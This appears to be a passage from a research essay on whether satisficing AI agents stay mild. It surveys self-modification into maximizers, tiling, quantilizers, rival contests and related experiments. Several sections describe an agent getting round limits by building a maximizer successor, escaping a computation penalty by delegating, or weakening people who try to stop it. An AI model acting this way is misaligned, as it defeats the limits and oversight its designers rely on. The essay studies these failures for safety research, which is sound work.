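The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so the satisficer, which sometimes decides differently, can't do better on average. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds where others penalize an agent just for being a maximizer, whatever it actually does. A commenter suggested that modest demands would provoke less opposition than an attempt to take over the world, but that doesn't meet the exception, because a maximizer could make modest demands too if they worked better.

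Whatever strategy the satisficer has for reaching θ, it could instead become a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. Armstrong says this is the easier way to reach θ if the strategy is complicated and the change is simple.

The inequality alone shows only that the satisficer's rule permits the agent to become a maximizer. Suppose θ = 0.95, and the agent expects a 0.96 chance of success if it stays a satisficer and 0.99999 if it becomes a maximizer. Both options meet the threshold, so the rule doesn't favour either. Armstrong's conclusion that the agent wants to change also requires it to favour whichever acceptable option is easiest. Since the agent's choice can depend on the order of its search, the conclusion follows only if it considers easy options first and self-modification is among them.

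Whether building a maximizer is easy depends on whose effort counts. In the pink-car example, plan C uses a million units of resources, but the maximizer might use nearly all of them after the agent has built it. Suppose writing the maximizer's code takes half a unit and painting the car takes one. The agent will build the maximizer if it counts only its own effort, but will paint the car if it also counts the resources the maximizer uses.

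Another commenter asked why an agent that already expects to reach its threshold wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer meets the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not, because an agent that was always content to stay a satisficer would never get anything done. This reply seems too hasty, because if the agent has a plan for painting the car pink and expects to carry it out, staying a satisficer also meets the requirement and the car ends up pink. The problem arises only if the agent treats its forecast of success as a reason to do nothing, which makes the forecast false.

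The permission also covers maximizers of unrelated goals. If the agent only has to get a button pressed, then for almost any other goal v, either a maximizer of v or a maximizer of −v will press it, since pressing it can't lower both v and −v.

Having several thresholds narrows the choice of successors. An agent that needs enough of two things may have to reject a maximizer of the first if it would destroy the second. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong replied that such an agent reduces to an ordinary satisficer whose utility is the smaller of the two surpluses over target. The reduction isn't exact. Suppose a coin toss decides which goal ends up 3 above its target and which ends up 1 below. Each goal averages 1 above target, so the original agent is satisfied, but the smaller surplus is always −1, so the ordinary satisficer is not. Armstrong is still right that an agent with the combined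 goal could accept a maximizer of that goal. The commenter thought such a maximizer would at least find it harder to neglect what people care about, especially if the combination covered hundreds of goals.

### Sally's game show

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she won't be able to refuse nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects

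> if she stays a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
>
> if she becomes a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

The same thing can happen with a probability of success. Suppose θ = 0.95 and the weather is equally likely to be damp or dry. On a damp day, the agent's best chance of success is 0.92. On a dry day, a quick coat of paint succeeds with probability 0.95 and a careful coat with probability 0.98. If the agent will settle for the quick coat on a dry day, its overall chance is 0.935, which is below the threshold. As a maximizer, it would use the careful coat and reach 0.95.

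The case works only if Sally's target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a lower target, she can stay as she is, and with a higher one, even a maximizer would fall short. She also doesn't have to become a maximizer. Raising her target to ten for the evening would make her refuse the first prize and give her the same average of nine.

One reply is that Sally should choose a complete strategy before the toss instead of judging each move separately. Refusing the first prize averages nine paperclips, and accepting it averages 8.5. Only refusing meets her target, so she adopts that strategy and keeps to it without modifying herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. He added that one with limited computing power might still become a maximizer in case it couldn't work out all the right strategies in advance. Another commenter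 thought the resemblance was weaker, because the satisficer still uses its usual tie-breaker when several strategies meet the target. With a target of 8.5, for example, Sally could accept the nine paperclips.

Capping her goal also removes the effect. If Sally gets no value from a tenth paperclip, she expects 8.5 whether or not she changes, so she has no reason to change. A cap can even give her a reason not to change. Suppose she will later choose between nine paperclips for certain and a 10% chance of 1,000. An uncapped maximizer would take the gamble, which averages 100 paperclips. Under a cap of nine, the gamble is worth only 0.9, so becoming an uncapped maximizer would lower her expected value by 8.1.

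This works only if the cap applies to each outcome. One commenter instead proposed a utility equal to the expected number of paperclips, capped at nine. The gamble would then count as nine, the same as the sure thing, so Sally would be indifferent between staying as she is and becoming a maximizer.

### What a successor inherits

A cap on each outcome is part of Sally's goal, and agents generally have reason to pass on their goals. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, which tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. For the same reason, an agent that values only the first nine paperclips will want successors that do the same.

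A satisficer's threshold θ is in its decision rule, not in its utility function U. When it considers a successor, it checks whether the successor's expected utility reaches θ, which it can do without knowing whether the successor has a threshold. It may therefore give the successor U but not θ.

A cap doesn't stop an agent from checking endlessly. A probability threshold would, but a successor may lack it. A designer can't solve this by writing a 0.95 threshold into a utility function over outcomes, because in any one outcome the car is either pink or it isn't.

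The constrained agent is better protected because it breaks ties by resource use. If it counts what its successors use, plan C ranks far below plan A. But it can still accept a successor without a threshold, as long as that successor would carry out plan A. For example, it could accept a successor that maximizes the probability of success minus 0.0001 for each unit used, since that successor would give plan A a score of 0.9599 and plan B a score of 0.899. If the successor later discovered a plan that uses 200 units and has a 0.999 chance of success, it would switch, whereas the original agent would keep to plan A.

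In Arbital's terms, satisficing is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer will approve a similar successor, but it isn't reflectively stable, because it may also approve a maximizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "other-izer" problem, also described there, is to find a better rule that suits an agent with limited computing power, makes sense for an AI with a limited task, and is at least reflectively consistent and preferably stable. Maximizing fails the first requirement, since no real agent can compute the expected utility of every possible action.

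Arbital also describes the "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. This is more realistic than maximizing, and a meliorizer can approve another meliorizer. But if it expects to do better as a maximizer, its rule requires it to become one. In that respect it is worse than a satisficer, which usually can become a maximizer but doesn't have to.

Research on "tiling", named by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor, examines which properties an agent will keep as it modifies itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces the work to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some criterion. To approve a successor that reasons in the same way, such an agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a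 result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle because a consistent formal system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. Armstrong later observed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

Demski and colleagues prove that a maximizer that chooses a complete policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. The fairness assumption rules out Armstrong's exception, in which others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act exactly as the altered robot would have. Because the world is fair, both policies have the same expected utility.

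The proof also applies to a satisficer that chooses complete policies. If becoming a maximizer would pass the threshold, acting like one would too, so the satisficer never needs to rewrite itself. So Sally can stay as she is when she plans the whole evening in advance. But the proof doesn't rule out her rewriting herself, and a satisficer that acts exactly like a maximizer is just as dangerous as one.

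Demski and colleagues find their theorem unsatisfying because no powerful agent could settle its response to every situation in one huge computation. A realistic agent has to trust later versions of itself without knowing what they will decide. For agents that choose one action at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that the choices don't work against each other.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that must press a red or green button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other press will probably be red, it presses red too. This agent would gain by modifying itself to choose complete policies, much as Sally gains by changing before the coin toss.

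### Forbidding the agent to build a maximizer

If an agent has low impact as its secondary goal and counts the effects of everything it builds, it should refuse to build a machine that covers the galaxy in pink cars, because that machine would have an enormous impact. However, the agent might still build a maximizer to help it reduce its impact, and this successor would exploit any flaw in the impact measure even more than the agent would.

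Giving the impact goal its own threshold wouldn't solve this, because that threshold would also be part of the decision rule. The agent could accept any successor whose estimated impact was under the limit, including one with no limit.

In the comments on his post, Armstrong called it "very tricky" to code a direct ban on unleashing or becoming a maximizer "or something similar". Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which forces one part of the environment to a particular temperature. A ban that covers thermostats would stop the agent from keeping its paint shop warm, but one that allows them would let it add any number of devices that each control one part of the world without being a complete agent.

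A ban on maximizers could also fail to cover other dangerous machines. One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that a satisficer might build a self-copying paperclip machine, which would be extremely dangerous but not close to a maximizer.

Limiting the agent's own effort won't work either, because building a powerful AI may take less effort than doing the job. Arbital notes that even a clever enough person who is trying not to work unreasonably hard may eventually get lazy and build an AI to do the work. It suggests counting the optimizing power of anything the agent creates toward the agent's own limit, so that building an equally mild AI could be acceptable. This would require a measure of optimizing power, which Arbital doesn't provide.

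*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests charging the agent for thinking. An embedded agent is one whose thinking takes place inside the world it acts on, for example on a computer chip, so its utility function can refer to that thinking. The post compares a search for plans to a machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays a cost c for each ticket and can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is x, the next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, by an average of (1 − x)/2, so

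> expected gain from another ticket = (1 − x)² / 2
>
> stop when x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

If tickets are free, the player never stops before getting a 1. If a ticket costs 0.00125 of the top prize, the player stops at 0.95.

This player maximizes expected winnings minus costs throughout, and the threshold results from that goal. Successors that inherit the goal should therefore inherit the threshold too, which isn't guaranteed for a plain satisficer's successors. The threshold limits only how much the agent searches, so the agent may still carry out an extreme plan if it thinks of the plan early and the plan needs little more computing.

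The weak point is delegation, because the agent can have another machine do its thinking if the penalty covers only the agent's own computing. But a penalty that covers everyone's computing would make the agent responsible for all future human thought. According to the post, a penalty between these extremes is very difficult to specify.

A flawed penalty might keep the agent from escaping it for a while. At the start, the agent hasn't delegated anything, so thinking still incurs a large penalty and it takes the first plan that is good enough. If enough ordinary plans are good enough, that plan probably won't be a way around the penalty. But once the agent escapes the penalty, it goes back to maximizing. A partial escape makes a full one more likely because the agent can search harder with less penalty. If the chance of escape is a constant one in 1,000 at each step, the agent has a 37% chance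 of still being mild after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. The author doesn't expect a straightforward version of the penalty to keep real agents mild.

A satisficer that repeatedly chooses at random among acceptable actions has the same problem if some of those actions turn it into a maximizer. Once it maximizes U, it would expect no gain from changing back, so even a small chance of becoming a maximizer at each step makes that outcome likely over enough steps.

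### When a quantilizer delegates

A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, because it can choose a plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. MIRI notes that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize.

Arbital adds that a maximizer would steer the world towards one unusual outcome. A quantilizer acts as if such an outcome could do enormous hidden harm, so it has a reason to reject the maximizer and spread its choices over many good outcomes.

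The protection also depends on delegation being rare. Suppose one painter in ten hands the job to a powerful optimizing program, and this gives the best chance of a pink car. A 0.1-quantilizer that learned from these painters would always use the program.

How the designer describes the actions also matters. People often run computer programs, but almost never ones designed to seize the county's paint supply. If the base distribution only has an entry for "run a program", the agent can choose that entry as often as the bound allows and then pick any program to run. An agent that quantilizes each edit separately could also write a maximizer through a long series of small, ordinary edits.

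The bound does protect well against another risk described on Arbital, that an optimizing process might arise unintentionally inside the agent. Such a process could corrupt the agent's ranking of plans and push the worst plan to the top. The quantilizer would still rarely choose that plan if people rarely do, because the bound holds for any ranking. This assumes the process can't also change how the agent draws its plans.

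### Reasons to fear a successor

So far, the agent has been sure that its successor would share its goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI can't count on this. The reasons people have to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering building one. Its successor could have different goals, would find resources and self-preservation useful for almost any goal, and might be too capable to stop.

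In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger AI starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the stronger AI a copy of its creator's objective may not help. If the objective rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the creator has built a better competitor. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, since training usually rewards an AI for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere.

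The two AIs could share an objective that counts all the paperclips, but the creator may not care about the objective it was trained on. Training can instead produce a goal that was only correlated with reward. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal. If its successor came to value casting metal, the successor would make more paperclips but still be a disaster from the first AI's point of view.

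Whether an AI acts on this fear depends on its ability to improve itself, to recognize the risk, and to make a successor share its goals. Salib argues that recognizing the risk is the easiest of these, since most people can do it, and that making a successor share one's goals is the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could do so safely. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time at about human level if the decision were left to AIs. The prediction is hard to test as long as people decide which systems to build. Salib also allows that an AI that learned early how to make a successor share its goals would have nothing to fear, and would improve itself as soon as it could.

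A satisficer may find building a maximizer unacceptable if it fears that the maximizer will have a different goal. Plan C's 0.99999 chance of success assumes that the new maximizer wants the car to be pink. If there is a 10% chance that it will want something else and leave the car alone, plan C's chance of success falls to about 90%, below the 0.95 threshold. Armstrong's inequality doesn't help here, because it compares a satisficer of U with a maximizer of the same U.

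Salib's argument is strongest for trained systems, whose goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet read. Armstrong's satisficer is more like a program with a separate utility function, U. It could change one line, from "accept anything above θ" to "take the best", and leave U untouched. An agent that can modify itself as easily as Armstrong assumes therefore has little reason to fear the result. A trained system has more reason to fear it, and would also find the change much harder to make.

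An agent that fears its successor will have the wrong goal is protecting its own goal, which may be much narrower than what people want. A satisficer will accept about a 5% risk that its successor has the wrong goal, since plan C still meets the threshold at that risk. If its own goal is only to have one pink car by Friday, it also has no reason to care what the successor does after Friday.

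## Does the threshold survive competitors?

So far, the agent painting a car pink has faced only accidents, such as a jammed spray gun. Suppose a second agent wants the same car to be blue. Each can spend resources on paint, guards and lawyers, and whatever one spends lowers the other's chance of success.

### The price of beating a rival

Economists often describe such struggles with a formula that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, which *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls arguably the most popular model of winner-take-all contests. If the agent spends x and its rival spends y, then

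> chance of success = x / (x + y)

*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) lists warfare, lobbying for favours, and competition in research among the situations that contests describe. Applying the formula to a threshold takes one step of algebra:

> x / (x + y) ≥ θ
>
> x ≥ θy / (1 − θ)

The agent therefore has to spend 9 times as much as its rival at θ = 0.9, 19 times at 0.95, and 99 times at 0.99. These multiples follow from the formula and aren't measurements of real agents. They also depend on how strongly a spending advantage affects the chance of success, which a more general version of the formula represents by raising each side's spending to a power r. At θ = 0.95, the agent needs about 7 times its rival's spending if r is 1.5, and 361 times if r is 0.5.

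If the rival is a maximizer that spends everything it has, an agent with θ = 0.95 and less than 19 times the rival's resources never reaches its threshold, so it spends everything too, just as a capped maximizer would. In a contest like this, a threshold restrains only an agent that is already overwhelmingly stronger. Even that agent has a reason to weaken its rival in advance, because each unit the rival can't spend reduces the amount the agent needs to spend by 19 units. The same reasoning applies when the rival is a group of people trying to stop the agent.

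If both agents have thresholds, they can't both be satisfied when those thresholds add up to more than 1, because their chances of success add up to 1. Two agents with equal resources and θ = 0.95 would each spend everything, end up with a 0.5 chance of success, and never turn to their secondary goals. If one had 20 times the resources of the other, it could reach 0.95 and turn to its secondary goal, while the weaker one spent everything. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (2023) uses the term "generalized satisfaction equilibrium" for this kind of outcome, in which some players are satisfied and none of the others can become satisfied by acting alone.

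An agent that puts a fixed value on success would fight less than one with a threshold. Suppose each agent values getting its colour at 100 units and subtracts what it spends. If it spends x and its rival spends y, it maximizes 100x/(x + y) − x, so against an identical rival it stops at 25 units, with a 0.5 chance of success. Threshold agents get the same chance but have no reason to stop at 25 units, or at any other amount before they run out.

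### When both agents can have enough

The conflict is this severe only because both agents want the same car. *A New Theoretical Evaluation Framework for Satisfaction Equilibria in Wireless Networks* (2018) studies a milder conflict between two radio transmitters. Each transmitter's power must exceed a set multiple of the interference it receives, which is background noise plus the fraction of the other's power that gets through.

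The same idea works for agents. Let a be the fraction of each agent's spending that gets in the other's way, and let n be a fixed obstacle, such as rust. The chance of success becomes x / (x + ay + n). If both agents have θ = 0.95 and spend the same amount, each needs

> x = 19n / (1 − 19a)

| Fraction of spending that interferes | Spending each agent needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19n |
| 0.01 | 23.5n |
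| 0.05 | 380n |
| 1/19 (about 0.053) or more | No amount is enough |

Two agents that paint different cars and occasionally compete for the same paint could both reach a 0.95 probability of success fairly easily. With a little more interference, the effort required rises steeply, and with slightly more, they can't both succeed. When two transmitters can both be satisfied, the wireless paper proves that there is a single pair of lowest powers that satisfies them, and that each does best by using no more than that. Compatible thresholds can therefore produce the restraint designers want.

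In games generally, modest aims are also easier for all players to satisfy at once. In a pure Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, and only about 63% of games have one. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) proves that nearly all games with many players have an equilibrium if one player will accept its second-best reply. This result is only loosely related to a probability threshold, since an agent's second-best reply might leave its probability of success far below 0.95.

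An agent that wants little may also meet less resistance. Suppose it has 100 units to spend. If asking for one car provokes one unit of opposition, the contest formula gives it a 0.99 chance of success. If seizing the paint factory provokes 50 units, its chance falls to 0.67, and the seizure no longer meets the threshold. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds that even an uncontrolled AI on its way to power might grant a satisficer's modest demands to placate a possible opponent.

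Bargaining is easier between agents whose goals can be satisfied. If one agent wants a pink car and the other wants a blue one, buying a second car ends the dispute, whereas two agents that each want as many cars as possible in their own colour would also fight over the second car. An agent with a 0.99 chance of success and a threshold of 0.95 can give up four percentage points and still meet its threshold. It might trade them for a small saving in resources, much as a risk-averse AI might accept a modest payment instead of rebelling. But a rival could also take those four points without offering anything in return, and the agent would have no reason to resist until its chance fell below 0.95.

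### Threats

A rival that knows the threshold can exploit it. Suppose it demands payment and threatens sabotage with a 10% chance of ruining the car if the agent refuses. Plan A's chance of success would fall from 0.96 to 0.864, which is below the threshold. A constrained agent considers resources only when choosing among plans that pass, so it would pay any price that still left it with a passing plan. An agent that valued a pink car at 100 units would pay at most 9.6. But the constrained agent would pay nothing to prevent a drop from 0.99 to 0.96, because the plan would still pass. The rival therefore needs a threat just large enough to push the chance of success below the threshold.

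The agent could protect itself by adopting a policy of never paying. Rivals that can predict this policy gain little from making threats, though a few may carry them out anyway. If a carried-out threat always ruins the car, plan A still meets the 0.95 threshold as long as rivals carry out threats no more than about 1% of the time. At θ = 0.8, the agent could refuse to pay and still meet the threshold even if they did so one time in six, so a lower threshold makes an agent harder to extort. An agent with a live switch can't rely on such a policy, because it recalculates when the threat arrives and may then decide to pay.

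A rival might also want only to exhaust the agent's resources. In the contest model with θ = 0.95, every unit the rival spends forces the agent to spend another 19 to stay at its threshold.

All these results about threats are deductions from the decision rules. They assume that the rival knows θ and can carry out its threats, so a designer could weaken those threats by keeping θ secret.

### Gambling when behind

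An agent that can't reach its threshold may fall back on making success as likely as possible, and this can make it reckless. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out a clear case. A gambler has a fraction f of the money needed and can stake any part of it on each bet. A win adds the stake to the gambler's money and a loss removes it, but the chance of winning each bet is below one half. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, describes their solution, called bold play, which is always to stake

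> the smaller of f and 1 − f

In bold play, the gambler bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A gambler who starts with $25, has a target of $100, and has a 0.4 chance of winning each bet will succeed by winning twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.16. Betting $1 at a time would succeed about once in 16 trillion attempts, because a long series of bets at bad odds almost always ends in ruin.

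A gambler who valued every dollar equally would refuse all these bets. The target makes them attractive, because money short of it is worth nothing in itself. At unfavourable odds, the gambler's average fortune can't increase, so the chance of reaching the target can't exceed f. To have a 0.95 chance, the gambler must already hold at least 95% of the target amount.

When the odds are favourable, many small bets are more likely to reach a target than one large bet. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.6 and wants to turn $100 into $200. Staking everything at once succeeds 60% of the time, while staking about a tenth of the current fortune each round succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average.

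A deadline can make bold bets the best choice again. Ekhad and Zeilberger give a formula for the best stake when a fixed number of rounds remains. With one or two rounds left, this gambler does best by staking everything, for a 0.6 chance of success. With three rounds left, the best opening stake is $50, for a 0.648 chance. So a rival that can't worsen an agent's odds might still lead it to gamble by leaving it less time.

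However, betting everything isn't always best, even at bad odds. Schweinsberg proves that when the casino limits each stake to an irrational fraction of the target, a gambler can sometimes improve on bold play by betting slightly less. According to *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, bold play can also stop being best when the target keeps rising. An agent faces something like a rising target when its rival spends more each month.

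Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that simply maximize total reward but have to stop if their budget runs out. Such an agent can't lose more than it has, so a disaster costs it no more than an ordinary failure that uses up its budget. They prove that the agent's attitude to risk depends on its budget and on how much time is left:

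| Budget | Time left | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Any | The action with the highest average reward |
| Small | Long | The action most likely to keep it going |
| Small | Short | The action with the best upside, ignoring how bad the losses could be |

In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's remaining goodwill. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1 point, give a moderate answer, which earns 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, or give an extreme answer, which earns 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer has the highest true average, at 7 points compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer. But if only one round remains and the assistant has 10 points, it can't lose more than 10, though the user may bear the rest of the loss. The moderate answer is then worth 8 points to the assistant and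 the extreme answer 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

A larger penalty for the disaster doesn't help, because the assistant already ignores everything beyond its last 10 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead suggest rewarding an action that can't lead to the disaster, if such an action exists.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a coin game on several language models from 2024 and 2025. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal odds. Starting with gold gives an average final wealth of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 all chose gold when told to reason as much as they needed, and silver when told to reason very little. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, every model chose silver. They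 present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

A threshold can make an agent safer in this game. If the agent needs only a 0.95 chance of finishing with $4, three silver coins guarantee the $4. If it needs $5, silver alone isn't enough, and its best chance is 0.5, which requires a gold coin. So an agent with an attainable target can be more cautious than one that maximizes average reward, but it may start gambling when a competitor puts that target slightly out of reach.

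### Which agents last

Competition can also work slowly, without any direct fight. Suppose that an agent has reached its threshold, spends part of its income on its secondary goal, and grows by 5% a period. A rival reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After 50 periods, the agent has fallen behind by a factor of

> (1.10 / 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 10

If the agent began with 99 times the rival's resources, then after 36 periods its advantage would drop below the 19-fold lead it needs for θ = 0.95. This doesn't matter if the car only has to be pink by Friday. But if the car has to stay pink for a century, the agent can foresee the problem, and has reason either to grow as fast as the rival or to stop the rival while it is still weak.

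This arithmetic assumes that the fastest average growth wins. Milton Friedman similarly argued that markets drive out firms that don't maximize profits. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a firm has random earnings and fails when its capital runs out. Profit means the expected value of what the firm pays out, with later payments counting for less. To maximize profit, the firm pays out nothing until its capital reaches a certain level, then pays out everything above that level. Because its capital never grows past that level, a run of losses is certain to use it up eventually, and the firm fails.

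Other firms can last forever. If a firm has average earnings m with variance s, pays out a steady amount w that is less than m, and starts with capital y, then

> chance of surviving forever = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

With m = 10, s = 100 and y = 40, a firm that pays out 5 a year has a 98% chance of never failing. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, nearly all the firms left after a long time will be ones that didn't maximize profits.

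This result offers only limited encouragement for thresholds, because the doomed firm is the one that stops accumulating at a fixed level and uses the surplus for something else, as an agent with a live switch might. The survivors let their reserves keep growing. Similarly, *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) proves that a gambler's strategy gives the best chance of surviving forever exactly when it gives the best chance of reaching each higher fortune before ruin. An agent whose goal is to survive forever therefore has no level of wealth at which it can safely stop seeking more.

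A threshold on the *probability* of survival fares better. In the example above, a firm that required only a 0.95 chance of surviving forever could pay out up to about 6.25 of its average annual earnings of 10. It could pursue a secondary goal indefinitely, provided it kept adding the rest to its reserves.

Dutta and Radner find one case in which Friedman is right. If anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors will fund only profit maximizers. If copying takes any time at all, firms with other aims can get funding too. Software is much easier to copy than a factory, so AI agents may come closer to this case than the firms Dutta and Radner had in mind.

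Research on investors gives more support to the worry about growth. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarize their 1992 result that if one investor's rule gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other, that investor eventually owns everything. Such a rule combines the highest saving rate in the market with bets that match the true probabilities. A rational investor can therefore lose everything to a less rational one who saves more. For example, if two investors earn the same returns but one saves 95% of its wealth each period and the other 90%, the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's grows about 15-fold in 50 periods. An agent that keeps spending on its secondary goal is like the investor who saves less.

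Maximizing average wealth isn't the winning rule either. When a bet pays even money and has a 60% chance of winning, an investor maximizing average wealth stakes everything every round, and the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6%. Betting a fifth of one's wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2% a round.

Caution may not make a modest agent less likely to survive competition. Blume and Easley report that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in a bounded economy with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. Survival then depends on how accurate investors' beliefs are and how much they value the future. The result covers investors who maximize expected utility, so it would apply to a risk-averse AI but not directly to an agent with a probability threshold. When markets are incomplete, even investors with correct beliefs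 can be driven out, because they may save less than overoptimistic ones.

Evolutionary models also leave some room for agents that don't optimize. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) finds that players who always choose the best reply to the previous generation don't necessarily drive out players who inherit a strategy that always does worse than some other strategy. Selection can also act only on agents that exist. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared markets to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". If every agent had a similar threshold, none would fall behind because of it.

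### What developers gain by removing a limit

Whether every agent has a threshold depends largely on developers, who compete with one another too. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could undermine thresholds. Two developers share a market worth 100. If both limit their agents, each gets 50. If only one removes its limit, its agents succeed slightly more often and it gets 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each unlimited agent also causes 60 units of expected harm, of which each developer bears 15 and the public bears 30. One developer's payoffs are then:

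| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival removes its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own limit | 50 | 15 |
| Removes its own limit | 55 | 20 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gains 5 by removing its limit. If both remove their limits, each ends up with 20 instead of 50. The same pressure could act gradually, with each developer raising θ a little above its rival's. A developer would do better to keep the limit, whatever its rival did, if it had to bear more than 20 of the harm its own agents cause, for example because courts made it pay damages.

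Satiation could face similar pressure. If it makes AIs lazier, as Redwood Research warns it might, developers have a commercial reason to leave their AIs' wants unsatisfied.

The pressure to remove limits is weaker when the developer or its customer pays for the extra certainty. A customer who values a pink car at 100 units would not pay for the 1,000 units that plan B uses, so the market would favour some kind of limit. Developers have the most to gain from removing limits when someone else bears the cost, as with pollution, or when customers use agents against each other, as in lawsuits and financial trading.

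Customers who use agents against each other could still benefit from a limit on both sides. When both agents value success at 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. If both agreed to spend only 10, each would have the same chance and save 15. But each would be tempted to cheat. Against a rival that spends 10, an agent does best by spending about 21.6, which raises its expected gain from 40 to about 47. The agreement would last only if each side could check what the other was spending, or if the penalty for breaking it were more than 7 units.

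## What experiments with learning systems show

The arguments about thresholds rely on exact rules, which systems that learn from data follow only approximately. A few experiments have tested how well these systems limit their optimization, aim at a target, or stop when they have enough.

### Quantilizers in three games

An early example is Carey's 2019 test of quantilizers, which used three games where the agent's stated reward differs from what the designer wants:

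| Game | What the designer wants | Stated reward | How a maximizer games it | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | The car reaches the finish line quickly | How far right the car is | It stays on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | The robot stays up and moves forward | How far the robot leans forward | It leans until it falls over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | A high score without trapping the ball | The game's score | It traps the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

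To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by stated reward, kept the best fraction q (from 0.5 down to 0.01), and trained a neural network to imitate those. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the stated reward.

The maximizer got a high stated reward in all three games but did badly at what the designer wanted. The quantilizers beat it in all three. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

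Quantilizers should have done best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applies. However, the guarantee covers only exact quantilizers, and Carey's networks were approximations. Lowering q didn't clearly raise even the game's score in Video Pinball, so the networks probably failed to learn what made the best demonstrations better. They also had very few demonstrations to learn from. At q = 0.01, about 38 remain in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

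The results support staying close to human behaviour more than they support selecting the best of it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, an agent that ignored the stated reward did better than both the maximizer and the quantilizers.

### Learning to aim at a target

*Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a student's internship project, supervised by Heitzig, that adapted Q-learning. A Q-learning agent learns how much total reward to expect after each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The adapted agents instead try to make their expected total equal a set amount. According to *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, the first results were promising in multi-armed bandits (repeated choices among the same options), but the agents fell short in more complex settings.

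One possible reason is that a bandit has no later states. In a longer task, the agent also needs good estimates of what it could still achieve from each later state, and a learning agent doesn't start with them. The internship lasted only two months and was the student's first project in reinforcement learning, so its failures aren't strong evidence against the approach.

### Thresholds for language models

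The method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a threshold. To see whether a threshold made sense for harmlessness, the researchers had a small language model answer test prompts, scored its responses with a reward model, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers suggest −12 as a threshold.

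The method builds a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

1. List the tokens that the original model considers most likely to come next.
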